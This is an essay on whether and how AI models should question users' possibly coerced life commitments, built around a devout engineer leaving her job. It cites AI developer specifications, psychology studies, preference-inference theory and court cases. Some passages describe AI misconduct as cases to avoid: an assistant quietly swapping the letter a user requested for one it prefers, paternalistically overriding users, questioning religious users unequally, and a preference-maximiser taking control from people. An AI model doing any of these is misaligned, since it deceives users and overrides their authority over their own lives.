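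With a sliding standard, however, an assistant's disapproval can still affect how much proof it requires. An assistant that regards leaving work as a serious harm will require strong proof that the engineer means it, while one that regards it as an ordinary choice will require almost none. A defender could reply that the standard should depend on harms the person herself recognises. The engineer would probably agree that running out of money is bad, but not that keeping house is. The assistant would then have reason to ask about money and her father's control over it, but not about whether she really believes in her religion.

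The procedure also gives little guidance if the check uncovers real coercion. A soft paternalist wants to restore a voluntary choice. In the damaged bridge case, a warning in Japanese would do that. But the assistant cannot make the father withdraw his threat, so it can only talk with the engineer about what to do while the threat stands.

### Talking about a suspect preference instead of diagnosing it

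Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) proposes a way to help people examine their commitments. The book is about development work, where outsiders often meet people who seem content with too little. It describes inappropriately adaptive preferences as ones that are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that formed under conditions bad for flourishing, and that the person might give up after examining them or living in better conditions. An outsider can't tell by observation whether the person would give up a preference, so the outsider can only suspect that it is inappropriately adaptive and has to test that suspicion by deliberating with the person.

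Suppose a mother regularly gives part of her food to her sons. A development worker might suspect that she thinks she deserves less than they do. When they talk, the mother may confirm this, or explain that her sons do heavy labour and the family lives on their wages. In the first case, the worker has reason to discuss what she is entitled to. In the second, the family needs more food or money, and a talk about self-worth would insult her.

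Unlike theories such as Oshana's, Khader's approach does not assume that such a woman lacks autonomy. It also goes further than Feinberg's procedure, which tests only whether a choice is voluntary. Khader lets outsiders start from a modest idea of what any human life needs, such as health and safety, if people from many cultures could accept it and the outsiders rely on persuasion. On that basis, an assistant has no reason to suspect the engineer's faith or her wish to run a household, since many people flourish that way, but it has some reason to talk with her about what would happen if the marriage went badly and she had no money of her own.

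An assistant is in a worse position than a development worker to have this conversation. A good worker may know a village for years, hear from several members of a household, and arrange a loan or a class that gives a woman a new option. The villagers can also question the worker's motives. The engineer's assistant hears only her side of the story and cannot change her circumstances, so it should be less confident in its suspicions and keep the conversation shorter.

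Some preferences will not change in a short conversation. Hill's Deferential Wife would probably answer every question by saying her husband's interests come first. A worker might return to the subject over several years as the woman's circumstances improved, but an assistant that raised it every week would add to the pressure on her. The intermediate position accepts that she may remain deferential.

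### The rules OpenAI and Anthropic have written

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026 and explained that models need to understand human values to act well in situations their instructions don't cover. A model could also use that understanding to overrule people.

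Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the changes in his newsletter thezvi, quoted OpenAI's passage on this danger. OpenAI does not want a model that follows instructions only literally, but it also rejects one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because such a model substitutes its own judgment. The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think, and it may raise these with her. It must not treat its prediction of her eventual choice "as a decision the user has already made". OpenAI's position is very nearly the intermediate one.

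OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version from a year earlier, already named user autonomy as a goal and mentioned paternalism, but its overview was mostly about control over the tool. OpenAI wanted users to be able to customise the assistant, and it let them override as many rules as possible implicitly. For instance, a request to talk like a realistic pirate was enough to permit swearing. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) added a reason for restraint. If models were trained to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be judging morality for a vast number of people. The model should therefore write a business plan for a tobacco company when a user wants one, without first asking the user to justify the business ethically.

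The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec goes beyond giving users control over the assistant. A user can have complete control and still use the assistant to avoid thinking. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency is now one of the spec's five core values, and supporting it means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This aim gives a model more reason to ask users questions, which also increases the risk that it will ask bad ones.

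OpenAI also added guidance on using memory and context, which matters here because the engineer mentioned the threat in an earlier conversation. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes the model comparing job offers for someone who once said that predictable hours were important. The model may use that priority if it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it. In another example, which Mowshowitz quotes in thezvi, a user asks the model to order pad thai, and a confirmation email from an earlier restaurant order shows that the user had noted a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI marks it as bad to order without mentioning the allergy, or to tell the new restaurant about it without asking the user first. The good reply mentions the earlier order and asks whether to add a note.

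The same approach suits the engineer fairly well, since it rules out both ignoring what she said about her father and acting on it without asking her. But a peanut allergy is a plain fact that she could confirm in one word, while her father's influence on her may be unclear even to her.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models, asks Claude to balance considerations including a person's immediate request, her deeper goals, her autonomy and her wellbeing. Respecting her autonomy means accepting her right to decide matters within her own life. For example, if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude may voice its concerns but should still try to fix it that way. Caring about her wellbeing means giving weight to her long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests.

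Askell and colleagues see that this care could become overbearing. They describe paternalism and moralising as disrespectful, and they warn Claude against making too many assumptions about what a user "really" wants. But they also describe "enabling unhealthy patterns" as corrosive. They apply the test of what a person would endorse on reflection to reliance on Claude. For example, someone who asks for code may be happy, on reflection, never to learn how to write it. This does not give Claude permission to serve the values that the engineer would supposedly have after reflection.

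The main difference is that OpenAI has a specific rule about predicted decisions, while Anthropic relies more on judgment. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, but can work badly in situations their writers did not foresee. If a GPT model filled half of the engineer's plan with routes back to work, a critic could point to the rule it broke. If Claude did the same, a critic would have to argue that it gave too much weight to her wellbeing and too little to her autonomy. But Anthropic's text does more to encourage Claude to notice fear. In one of its examples, a user says their boss will fire them unless they fix some code, and Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it.

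Neither company's rules settle the engineer's case. OpenAI's main example is an angry email that the user might regret, and sending one is rarely a considered commitment. The company adds that a person may recognise that a harder choice better serves their "deeper commitments", but for the engineer this could favour either her faith or her profession. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. His criticism is fair here, because the difficulty is knowing which commitment is deeper.

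OpenAI gives the example of a user who once said he was a committed Democrat and now asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should give him both sides' arguments unless he asks for a partisan account. This protects him from slanted news, but it doesn't settle how the model should respond if he joined the party under pressure from his family and now wants help working for it full time. Askell and colleagues give examples about code, essays and emotional support alongside their principles of autonomy and wellbeing. "Unhealthy patterns" could mean the father's threats, but a reader hostile to strict religion might apply the phrase to the whole community.

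Both companies also say that their models do not always behave as these texts describe. Sturgeon and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic's models scored low on accepting unusual values, but those models came before the constitution, so the score is not a test of it.

### Five responses to the engineer

Besides the engineer's request for a plan, her assistant has a record of the job searches and the unexplained threat.

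The AI system could simply comply. The position permits this, and requires it once she has answered a question about her situation or shown that she does not want to discuss it. Complying without comment on her first request would respect her decision but leave out something she might have wanted to consider. If there were no threat on record, simply complying would usually be best, and asking whether she was sincere would be intrusive.

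The assistant could also comply and inform by writing the whole plan, then pointing out that the couple would be exposed if her husband fell ill and that keeping her professional registration might make it easier to return. The position permits this because she can check the information and ignore it. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a tentative set of draft rules, recommends raising such points openly and separately, so that they aren't mistaken for part of the answer. Two sentences would be enough, and adding ten pages about returning to engineering would make it a different plan from the one she asked for.

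A third response is to ask one open question, such as "Is there anything about your situation that this plan should allow for?" Under this position, it is best to ask on her first request, preferably with a first draft of the plan attached, so that she does not have to satisfy the assistant before it helps her. She might say that the threat concerned her fiancé, and the assistant would then finish the plan. She might say that her father will cut her off unless she stops working, and that she has decided to accept his terms. The assistant would still finish the plan, and could offer to include savings in her own name. Or she might say that she would rather keep her job, and the assistant could help her work out how to do that and what to tell her father.

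The position also allows the assistant to argue against the plan instead, if it does so openly and addresses the plan itself, for instance by saying that six more months of salary would give the couple a safer start. Forethought advises an AI to state its view and its reason, then move on and help, because "it's their decision, not yours". Repeating the argument every time she asked about the budget would wear her down. Telling her that devout women waste their talents would be moralising, and OpenAI's tobacco example suggests that even a relevant ethical objection should not keep a user from getting the help she requested.

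Finally, the assistant could quietly do something else, such as drafting a request for unpaid leave and presenting it as the letter she needs. Under this position, the assistant may not do this even if it has predicted her wishes correctly. She cannot answer an argument she never sees, and she may send the letter without noticing the change. OpenAI has a similar rule for models that carry out tasks. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a model that books a business trip within a budget of $4,000 and may not exceed that limit even if doing so would serve the user's interests. Similarly, a benefit to the engineer would not give her assistant authority she had withheld. An open refusal to write the letter would be less serious, because she would know about it and could write the letter herself.

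Predictions can still help an assistant choose among the permitted responses. Forethought suggests asking whether the user would thank the AI for a new way of seeing her situation, either now or in hindsight. The AI would use this forecast to decide whether to speak, and the user would still decide what to do. Asking whether she would welcome the new perspective now is a better test than hindsight, because if the conversation changed what she cared about, she might later be grateful for the change whichever way it went.

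### Questions that push and people who cannot answer

Critics can object that a question may steer people as effectively as an argument. An example in Forethought's note unintentionally illustrates this. A bored product manager asks about a new career, and the note recommends mentioning social impact in case the idea appeals to him. When he says he wants something more meaningful, the note's model answer lists four things people mean by that, starting with helping a community or cause and contributing to something important for the world. He can reject all four, but the list makes some replies easier to give than others.

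The effect could be large across many users. Suppose a million people ask for help leaving a job, and one standard question leads 2% of them to change their plans. Then 20,000 people change their plans because of a sentence that a company chose. Some will be better off, but the company may have no way to tell which.

Defenders of the position can reply that saying nothing also influences people. An assistant that produces a polished resignation letter in seconds makes resigning easier. Since every design has some influence, designs should be judged by whether the person can see that influence and resist it. She can dismiss a single open question, asked alongside the help she requested, far more easily than she can notice an option the assistant left out. This reply is good for a confident adult like the engineer, but weaker for someone who regards the assistant as an authority and takes any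 question as a judgment on their choice.

Choosing whom to question is also a judgment. Assistants already respond unequally to matched requests about religion, and one that questioned only religious users, however politely, would continue that bias. A partial remedy is to apply the same rule to every commitment and ask only when a step is hard to reverse and there is a specific sign of pressure. Developers could then test the rule by swapping religious details for secular ones. If the assistant questions the engineer, it should also question a man whose secular father has threatened to disown him unless he joins the family law firm.

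Under Forethought's draft, an AI should hold back a point if the user is likely to find it preachy, which creates a subtler inequality. Irritable users would receive fewer questions than polite ones, and people who have learned to defer to others are often polite. A fixed threshold would treat irritable and polite users alike but annoy more people.

It is fairest for an AI system to question someone who has asked it to. Suppose a user has told ChatGPT to stop him ordering sweets on impulse, and he later asks for a chocolate fondant. According to Clubic, OpenAI wants the model to check with him and order it if he confirms, but not to ask if he wants cupcakes for his child's class. The engineer has given no such instruction, so questioning her needs another justification.

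The hardest objection concerns people who cannot answer freely. If the engineer's father reads her messages, a question from the AI that mentions his threat will show him that she talked about it. OpenAI's privacy examples include keeping a user's pregnancy out of an email to her colleagues, but they do not cover someone else reading the user's own screen. Anthropic tells Claude to treat instructions in an email that a user shares as information, not commands. So Claude would not have to follow instructions in a message she forwarded from her father, but this protection does not apply if he types them himself.

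An open question is safer because it mentions nobody. For every couple planning to live on one income, the assistant could also budget for savings in each partner's name and the cost of keeping up a professional registration. Every couple would see the same items, so the assistant would not be secretly departing from the engineer's instructions, and the budget could help her even if she never replied.

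She might also want to tell the assistant to make her wait a week before it helps her resign. But under OpenAI's rules, as Mowshowitz explains in thezvi, a later instruction from the same user can cancel an earlier one. He thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly. A more binding instruction would help the engineer if she gave it before the pressure began, because her father could not cancel it by typing one sentence. But if he were the one to give it, he could order the assistant never to discuss jobs with her, and she might be unable to cancel that order. An assistant that follows the intermediate position but cannot tell who is typing will ask its question, receive a reassuring answer and write the resignation letter.

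## Can an outsider tell a coerced commitment from a chosen one?

The engineer might give a reassuring answer because she has made up her mind, or because her father is standing behind her. The three positions disagree about what an assistant should do next, and much of the disagreement depends on whether an outsider could tell these cases apart. Discounting a commitment makes sense only if the outsider is usually right about where it came from. Psychologists have studied how people decide what belongs to someone's real self, and their results give little reason to trust an outsider's intuition.

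### Seeing one's own values in other people

In the first of three studies by Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), 130 people read short stories about strangers who had changed, such as a neglectful father who became a loving one, or the reverse. They then chose whether the change came from the stranger's "true self" (the deepest and most essential part of a person), his "surface self" (things he had learned from society or other people), or neither. Participants chose the true self more often when the change was for the better. An assistant might justify discounting a commitment in much the same terms as the surface self, by saying that the person learned it from society or other people.

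The second study, with 201 people, used changes that liberals and conservatives disagree about. In one story an atheist became religious, and in another a sexist man came to treat women as equals. Participants rated how much the change came from something that had always been deep within the person. Liberals gave higher ratings to the liberal changes and conservatives to the conservative ones.

The third study concerned inner conflict. Some participants read about a man who believed that homosexuality was wrong but strongly desired other men, as some conservative Christians do. Others read about a man who felt distaste for gay people but had concluded on reflection that homosexuality was acceptable. Each participant judged whether the man's belief was part of his true self. Someone who identifies the true self with reflection should say yes about both men, and someone who identifies it with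 feeling should say no about both. Instead, liberals tended to accept the tolerant belief and reject the disapproving one, and conservatives did the opposite. By Frankfurt's test, the Christian's belief is his own, because he endorses it and disowns the desire, but liberal participants tended to see him as a gay man held back by doctrine.

The word "values" causes similar trouble. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) describes an earlier experiment about a man named Jim. In one version, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes gives in to a pull towards discrimination. In the other, he believes in discrimination but sometimes gives in to a pull towards equality. Both times he wishes the pull would go away. On the usual philosophical accounts, neither pull is one of his values, but people tended to say that Jim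 valued equality in the second version and did not value discrimination in the first. So an assistant that sets out to serve what the engineer "really values" relies on a phrase whose ordinary use depends partly on what the speaker approves of.

The original samples were small. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the first two studies with 803 Americans in a registered report, meaning reviewers approved the plan before any data were collected. Both effects reappeared. Participants attributed an average of 2.72 out of four good changes to the true self, compared with 2.14 out of four bad ones, an effect about half the original size (0.20 against 0.39 on a measure of how much of the variation it explains). The political effect was far larger than the original, at 0.35 against 0.04. On a nine-point scale, liberals rated liberal changes 6.11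 and conservative changes 4.89, while conservatives rated them 5.57 and 6.63. Chambers (2025) judged the replication a success in *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"*, the recommendation that followed peer review.

This tendency has many exceptions. People credited more than half of the bad changes to the true self, and in a story about a boss, they did so more often when the change was for the worse. Lee and Feldman left out the third study because they considered religion a sensitive and fast-changing subject in the United States, so their replication does not cover the man torn between belief and desire. They also found that people were slightly more likely to see the true self in a change that fitted social norms, with correlations of 0.10 to 0.30 for the political stories. If outsiders generally judge this way, someone with an unusual way of life is at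 a small disadvantage.

One of their additions had participants rate the surface self separately, from 0 to 100, and good and bad changes scored almost the same (47.4 and 47.6). Disapproval made people less willing to call a change the person's own, but no more willing to call it superficial. To discount a commitment, an outsider must also attribute it to something in the person's surroundings.

### Explaining a rival's beliefs by his upbringing

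In *When do circumstances excuse?*, Cullen studied that further step in five sets of experiments. In the last set, participants read about Sam, who grew up in a liberal or a conservative family and voted either as his parents did or against them. They rated the explanation that he voted this way because of how he was raised if he voted as his parents did, or because of his most cherished values if he voted against them. The analysis covered 295 liberals and 193 conservatives.

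Both liberals and conservatives gave more weight to upbringing when Sam had inherited the other side's politics. Conservatives rated upbringing 0.54 points higher than liberals did for a liberal Sam from a liberal family, and 0.65 points lower for a conservative Sam from a conservative family. Only conservatives clearly explained away a conversion to the other side. They were 1.2 points less willing than liberals to credit Sam's values when he became a liberal, but the two groups hardly differed when he became a conservative.

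Breaking with one's family is fairly good evidence of conviction, since it usually takes some sacrifice. Participants recognised this, and rated Sam's vote 0.64 points higher as an expression of his true self when he had broken with his family. But they added 0.92 points when his politics matched their own, so their agreement with him affected the rating more than the best evidence they had about him.

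Another of Cullen's experiments is closer to the engineer's case. Jane grows up in a Christian family that falls apart, and her mother pushes her out of the home. She makes Muslim friends, admires their moral seriousness, and converts because she comes to believe that Islam is the one true path to God. Among the 183 people in the analysis, those with more negative attitudes to Muslims were more inclined to attribute her conversion to her circumstances (a correlation of 0.48) and less inclined to see it as an expression of her true self (0.40). Jane has both a troubled history and a considered reason for converting, and readers who disliked her conclusion gave more weight to the history.

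People also count a fact about someone's upbringing in one case and mostly ignore it in another. In a third experiment, participants read about Tom, who lived in nineteenth-century America and either owned slaves or helped them escape. Some were told that he grew up on his side of the conflict only because a family there had adopted him as a baby. This made them see owning slaves as much less expressive of his true self, but it made almost no difference to how they saw helping slaves escape.

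New facts about the person may not correct the judgment either. Cullen told some readers that Mark, a Christian who had vowed celibacy and then slept with a male friend, was rarely attracted to men. These readers thought he was less likely to do it again, but their preferred explanations for what he did barely changed. Readers' attitudes to gay men predicted their explanations much better than this information did, in both North American and Indian samples.

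Strohminger, Knobe and Newman's *The True Self* reviews evidence that people in Russia, Singapore and Colombia, and even misanthropes, think others are good deep down. On this view, if a stranger's commitment looks bad, something outside her must have caused it. Cullen observes that thinking this way gives people no particular reason to respect her stated preferences, and may make coercing her seem easier to justify than it should.

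All of these participants judged invented strangers from about a paragraph of text. A friend who had known Jane for years might do better, but an assistant that has seen a few messages is closer to the participants' position than to the friend's.

### Whether a language model would pick up the habit

Developers train assistants first on human writing and then, in part, on human ratings of their replies. Either stage could pass on the habit of attributing people's views to their surroundings. If liberal writers attribute conservatives' views to their churches, and conservative writers attribute liberals' views to their universities, a model learns to produce both explanations. Ratings then favour some explanations over others. Suppose a rater compares two draft replies to the engineer who plans to give up her career. In one, the assistant helps with her plan, and in the other it gently asks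 what her upbringing taught her to want. A rater who thinks women should keep their careers may find the second reply more perceptive without noticing why. If most raters share that outlook, training will repeatedly reward such replies.

This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Grok's contrasting replies to the Catholic and the Buddhist fit the pattern Cullen found, but the tests of assistants described earlier did not use stories like Sam's. Developers could also train against the habit, and they can check a model more thoroughly than anyone can check a human adviser, because they can ask it thousands of matched questions.

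Researchers could test this directly by giving a model all four versions of Sam and counting how often it mentions his upbringing and how often his values. They could do the same with a woman who leaves engineering for her faith and one who leaves her faith for engineering. A model without the habit would mention values more often for people who had broken with their families, whatever they had chosen instead.

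### Why watching for longer does not settle it

An assistant with no such bias would still face a problem of logic. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied machines that try to work out what people want by observing them. They describe a person with three objects. The policy, *π*, is what she does in every situation. The reward function, *R*, is how much she wants each action in each situation. The planner, *p*, is how she gets from wanting to acting, and includes all her biases, fears and lapses. Together they satisfy

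*p*(*R*) = *π*

The observer sees only the policy *π* and has to infer the planner and the reward function *R*. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that some planner connects every policy to every reward function, because there is always a planner that produces *π* whatever *R* is. The engineer's behaviour therefore fits both a woman who wants to stop work and acts sensibly, and a woman who wants to keep working but whose fear makes her do the opposite. Observing her for longer would not help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. Asking her would not help either, because her answers are part of that behaviour.

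Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory, and show that this fails here. Three absurd theories are about as short as any that fit. In one, the engineer wants nothing and merely behaves as she does. In another, she wants exactly what she does and is perfectly rational. In the third, she wants the opposite of everything she does and is perfectly perverse. A sensible theory has to describe her actual biases in detail, so it is probably longer, though the authors argue for this point informally and call it a conjecture. Any sensible theory also has a mirror image of about the same length. If −*p* is the planner that treats every want as its opposite, then

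(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = *π*

so reversing both her wants and her way of acting on them predicts the same behaviour.

The same notation can describe both manipulation and coercion. Suppose the engineer would keep her job if left alone but resigns when her father interferes. One theory is that she acts rationally in both situations but wants different things in them. Another is that she wants the same things throughout and her father has overridden them. Both theories fit everything she does. If her father simply threatens her, a third possible theory is that she wants the same things as before and giving in has become her best option. An outsider needs something besides her behaviour to decide between these theories.

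Armstrong and Mindermann call that extra ingredient a normative assumption. It is a belief about what people are likely to want, or what counts as acting reasonably, that cannot come from observation alone. Many researchers have assumed that people mostly choose what they want and that their mistakes are random. This assumption lets a machine infer preferences, but the inferences go wrong because human mistakes follow patterns. A person who repeatedly gives in to the same fear would appear to want what she does out of fear.

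Another possible assumption concerns how someone reaches a decision. Alice is playing poker with Bob, holds a strong hand and stays in. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and in this hand the two aims are exact opposites. If she stayed in because her cards made her expect to win, she wants the money. If she stayed in because Bob's confidence made her think she would probably lose, she wants to flatter him. Her action is the same in both cases, but her reasoning shows her aim if the observer can interpret it correctly. Interpreting a computer program's reasoning is hard, and interpreting a brain's is much harder.

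In judging coercion, the obvious assumption is that what people say when nobody can punish them is a better guide to what they want than what they say under threat. Most people would accept this whether or not they approve of the engineer's plan. It is still an assumption, and a devout woman might object that she is at her best among people who hold her to her promises.

Judging other people's wishes may still be possible despite the proof. People do it all the time and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share normative assumptions. The true-self experiments suggest that one shared assumption is that other people, deep down, want what the observer thinks is right. The deference default also relies on an assumption, that people usually say what they want and act on it, but the engineer has the advantage of being able to see and correct this one.

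Armstrong and Mindermann also warn that if a person is less than perfectly rational, a machine that simply tries to maximise what she wants can gain by taking control away from her. They acknowledge that their mathematics does not yet represent self-determination, so nothing in it counts against taking that control.

### How little "I chose this" reveals

In practice, an assistant judges whether a commitment was coerced from its own assumptions and suspicions and from what the user says. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of people who chose freely say "I chose this" when asked, but so do 80% of people under coercion, because they are afraid or have persuaded themselves that it is true. The statement would then be weak evidence of a free choice, as would a denial of pressure.

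An assistant that begins with a 30% suspicion that the engineer is under coercion should then calculate

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.24 / 0.87 ≈ 28%

An assistant that begins at 60% should calculate

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.48 / 0.84 ≈ 57%

Both assistants have reasoned correctly, but their levels of suspicion still differ almost as much as before. How they treat her depends on how suspicious they were at the start, which an outsider's politics can influence. She would have to make the statement 11 times, each time as independent evidence, to lower the second assistant's suspicion to the first's starting level. Repeating herself would not achieve this, because whatever led her to say it once would probably lead her to say it again.

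An automatic detector that combined many clues would help less than its accuracy suggests. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are under coercion, and that a detector correctly classifies 80% of coerced users and 80% of free users. It flags 80 coerced users, but also 180 of the 900 free users. Only 80 of its 260 flags, or about 31%, are correct, and it misses 20 coerced users.

How often a flag is correct depends heavily on the share of users who are under coercion. If only 10 in 1,000 were, the same detector would flag 8 of them and 198 free people, so about 4% of its flags would be correct. In a service for people leaving abusive homes, where perhaps half the users are under coercion, 80% would be correct. The share is probably lower for a general assistant, but nobody can determine it from the conversations alone.

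An overall accuracy of 80% can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose that 90 of the 900 free users belong to strict religious communities, and the detector wrongly flags half of them. If it also wrongly flagged 135 of the other 810, or about 17%, the total would still be 180 false flags and the overall accuracy would not change. But free users in these communities would be three times as likely as other free users to be wrongly flagged.

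### Measuring what people hide

People who defend looking behind stated commitments can answer that hidden dissent exists and that researchers have found ways to measure it. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran described preference falsification, in which people misrepresent what they want because of social pressure. His best-known example is communist Eastern Europe, where governments that seemed secure collapsed within months in 1989 once people saw how many others shared their discontent.

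Small differences in people's willingness to speak can hide widespread dissent from an outsider. Suppose ten women in a community would all like to keep their jobs after marriage, but each will say so only after a certain number of others have. The first needs no one to speak before her, the second needs one person, the third needs two, and so on. Once the first woman speaks, the second follows, then the third, until all ten have spoken. But if the second woman needed two others to speak before her, only the first would speak. An outsider would see unanimous dissent in the first case and a single complainer in the second, although the women want the same thing in both.

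Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott ran a similar test in Saudi Arabia, where custom at the time usually gave husbands the final say over whether their wives worked. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), they gathered 500 young married men in Riyadh, in groups from the same neighbourhoods, and asked them anonymously whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. About 87% said yes, and roughly three-quarters underestimated how many others in their group had agreed.

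The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Of the men who learned it, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the others. Several months later, about 16% of the wives of men who learned the figure had applied for a job outside the home, compared with about 6% of the other wives. The researchers did not find a clear rise in the number of wives employed outside the home.

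This is strong evidence that a community can look more united than it is. The engineer's father may be enforcing a rule that most of his neighbours privately dislike, perhaps because he thinks they would disapprove if he didn't. But the researchers measured husbands' opinions, not whether any particular wife wanted to work. The experiment also changed behaviour without anyone deciding whose preferences were authentic. The researchers gave the men a fact about their neighbours, and the men decided what to do with it. An assistant that knew of a reliable survey of the engineer's community could likewise tell her the results and let her decide what to do with them.

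Other methods hide individual answers even from the researcher. In a list experiment, half the participants receive three harmless statements and the rest receive the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "a married woman should be free to keep her job". Everyone reports how many statements they agree with, but not which ones. If the first group averages 1.4 and the second averages 2.1, about 70% agree with the sensitive statement.

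For the same reason, the method cannot reveal the engineer's answer. It could give an assistant a better starting suspicion than a hunch, which matters because that suspicion has so much influence. But the method measures how many people privately dissent, not how many are coerced. And if 30% of women in her community privately wanted to keep their jobs, an assistant that doubted her commitment for that reason would be judging her by what her neighbours want.

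Kuran also noted that anonymous questions can reveal dissent people are hiding, but not dissent they never had the chance to form. If nobody voices an objection for long enough, people stop hearing the arguments for it, and a later generation may sincerely accept what an earlier one only pretended to accept.

### Signs that do not depend on the commitment

An outsider can be less swayed by whether they approve of a commitment if they look for signs that would count equally whatever the person decided. In undue influence cases, courts use several such signs, none of them conclusive, to judge whether someone signed a will or contract under another person's control.

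| Sign | What an assistant might learn | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Someone will withdraw money, housing or contact if she decides otherwise | The threat concerned something else |
| Isolation | Someone restricts whom she may meet or call | She chose a secluded life and can leave it |
| Control of money or documents | Someone else keeps her wages, bank card or passport | The couple pool their money and she can use it freely |
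| Surveillance | Someone reads her messages or answers for her | The family shares one device |
| Answers that change in private | She says she wants to resign on a shared account, and that she does not when alone | She is telling the assistant what she thinks it wants to hear |

A simple way to check a supposed sign of coercion is to ask whether it would still be worrying if the commitment were reversed. A threat by the engineer's father to cut her off would be just as worrying if he wanted her to keep her job as if he wanted her to quit. The same holds if a secular husband hides his wife's passport to stop her joining a convent. "She comes from a strict church" and "she wants to stay at home" fail the check, because nobody would treat their opposites as signs of coercion.

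Specific signs can also be much stronger evidence than a general assurance. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone else holds the passports of 40% of people under coercion and 4% of free people. Learning this about a user would raise a 30% suspicion of coercion to about 81%, and a 10% suspicion to about 53%. Evidence is stronger when the two groups differ more, and they differ little in how often they say "I chose this."

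Neutrally worded signs of coercion may still affect some groups more than others. Poor families are more likely to share a phone, and in some communities most couples pool their earnings. An assistant that treated either fact as suspicious would often question people who chose freely. It would do better to ask about the practical control that Oshana emphasises, such as whether the engineer could use her own money, call a friend without permission, and come home if she changed her mind.

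Kuran's work suggests that people speak more freely when nobody can punish them, but they may still adjust what they say in private to suit an AI assistant. A religious woman who expects the assistant to favour careers may play down her faith when she talks to it, just as she may play down her ambition in front of her father. If her answer changes in private, at least one audience is affecting what she says, but the change doesn't show which answer she would stand by.

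Evidence of pressure also does not prove that the pressure caused the commitment. Even if the engineer's father made his threat to get her to stop working, she might have decided to leave a year earlier. A message to a friend from that time would be better evidence of this than anything she could tell the assistant now.

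## What happened when institutions overrode commitments or let them stand

Courts and other institutions have often had to decide whether someone's stated commitment was her own, and they have had far better means of finding out than an AI assistant has. Courts, for example, can call witnesses, order people to produce old messages and hear both sides. Their record gives some idea of the harm done by overriding a genuine commitment or leaving a coerced one alone, although researchers have studied the effects of overriding commitments much more closely.

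### Guardians for adult converts

In the 1970s, some American parents concluded that new religious movements had taken over their adult children's minds. Some of these parents hired deprogrammers, who held members against their will and argued against the group's teaching until they gave it up. Holding an adult this way is normally a crime, so parents looked for legal authority to do it. In California they tried conservatorship, a form of guardianship used mainly to protect the property of people who could not manage it. The law also covered anyone "likely to be deceived or imposed upon by artful or designing persons".

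The leading case is the California Court of Appeal's *Katz v. Superior Court* (1977). In March 1977, a San Francisco judge made the parents of five adult members of Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church temporary conservators of their children. The parents' lawyers argued that the members' behavior was determined by fear and guilt imposed from outside, not by their own decisions. One father testified that his 25-year-old daughter had her own mind, but that something controlled it, as in hypnosis.

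The parents' psychiatrist interviewed the members for about an hour and a quarter and reported that they gave answers from a limited stock, knew little about current events and had a "child-like inappropriate smile". Much of what he described would also fit a contented novice in a strict monastery. He also testified that the 25-year-old had no standard psychiatric diagnosis. A psychologist found signs of coercion in drawings she had asked the members to make. The members' own experts also examined them and found nothing wrong.

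Two former members gave more useful evidence, because they described what the Church did. They said it recruited under other names, kept newcomers busy from early morning until after midnight, and taught them to treat doubts as personal failings. The five members confirmed that recruiters had not mentioned the Church at first. But they said nobody had physically restrained them, and that one of them had left for four days to think before returning.

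The appeal judges set aside the orders for the two members who were still contesting them. In their view, the phrase about artful persons had some meaning when someone was losing property, but was too vague to apply to ideas, since advertising exposes everyone to artful people. They also held that the state could not take away the freedom of an adult who could provide her own food, clothing and shelter. A judge who asks whether faith or "coercive persuasion" changed someone's life, they reasoned, is already questioning the faith. Parents with evidence of mental illness could use the ordinary procedure for treating it, and the criminal law dealt with duress and physical restraint.

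The other three members had by then dropped their challenge and accepted the conservatorships, less than three weeks after the trial judge's order. Their parents could see this as the return of their real children, but someone held by people determined to change her mind might also give in to end the pressure. The lawyer for one of the three told the court he could not establish whether she had signed freely. The intervention had therefore left her new statement open to the same doubt her parents had raised about her old one.

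The court granted the conservatorships after a hearing of more than two weeks, at which the members had lawyers, and meant them to last about a month. These safeguards did not prevent the mistake, because the hearing concerned a theory of mind control under which devotion itself could count as a symptom, and a month was long enough to change what a member wanted before she regained her freedom.

### How many converts stayed

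If the Church really controlled minds, its methods should have been hard to resist. The sociologist Eileen Barker (2011) describes studying the movement in Britain with independent funding and a complete membership list. She chose people from the list at random and interviewed them, usually for eight hours or more. Her surveys covered 224 members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend (British Religion in Numbers).

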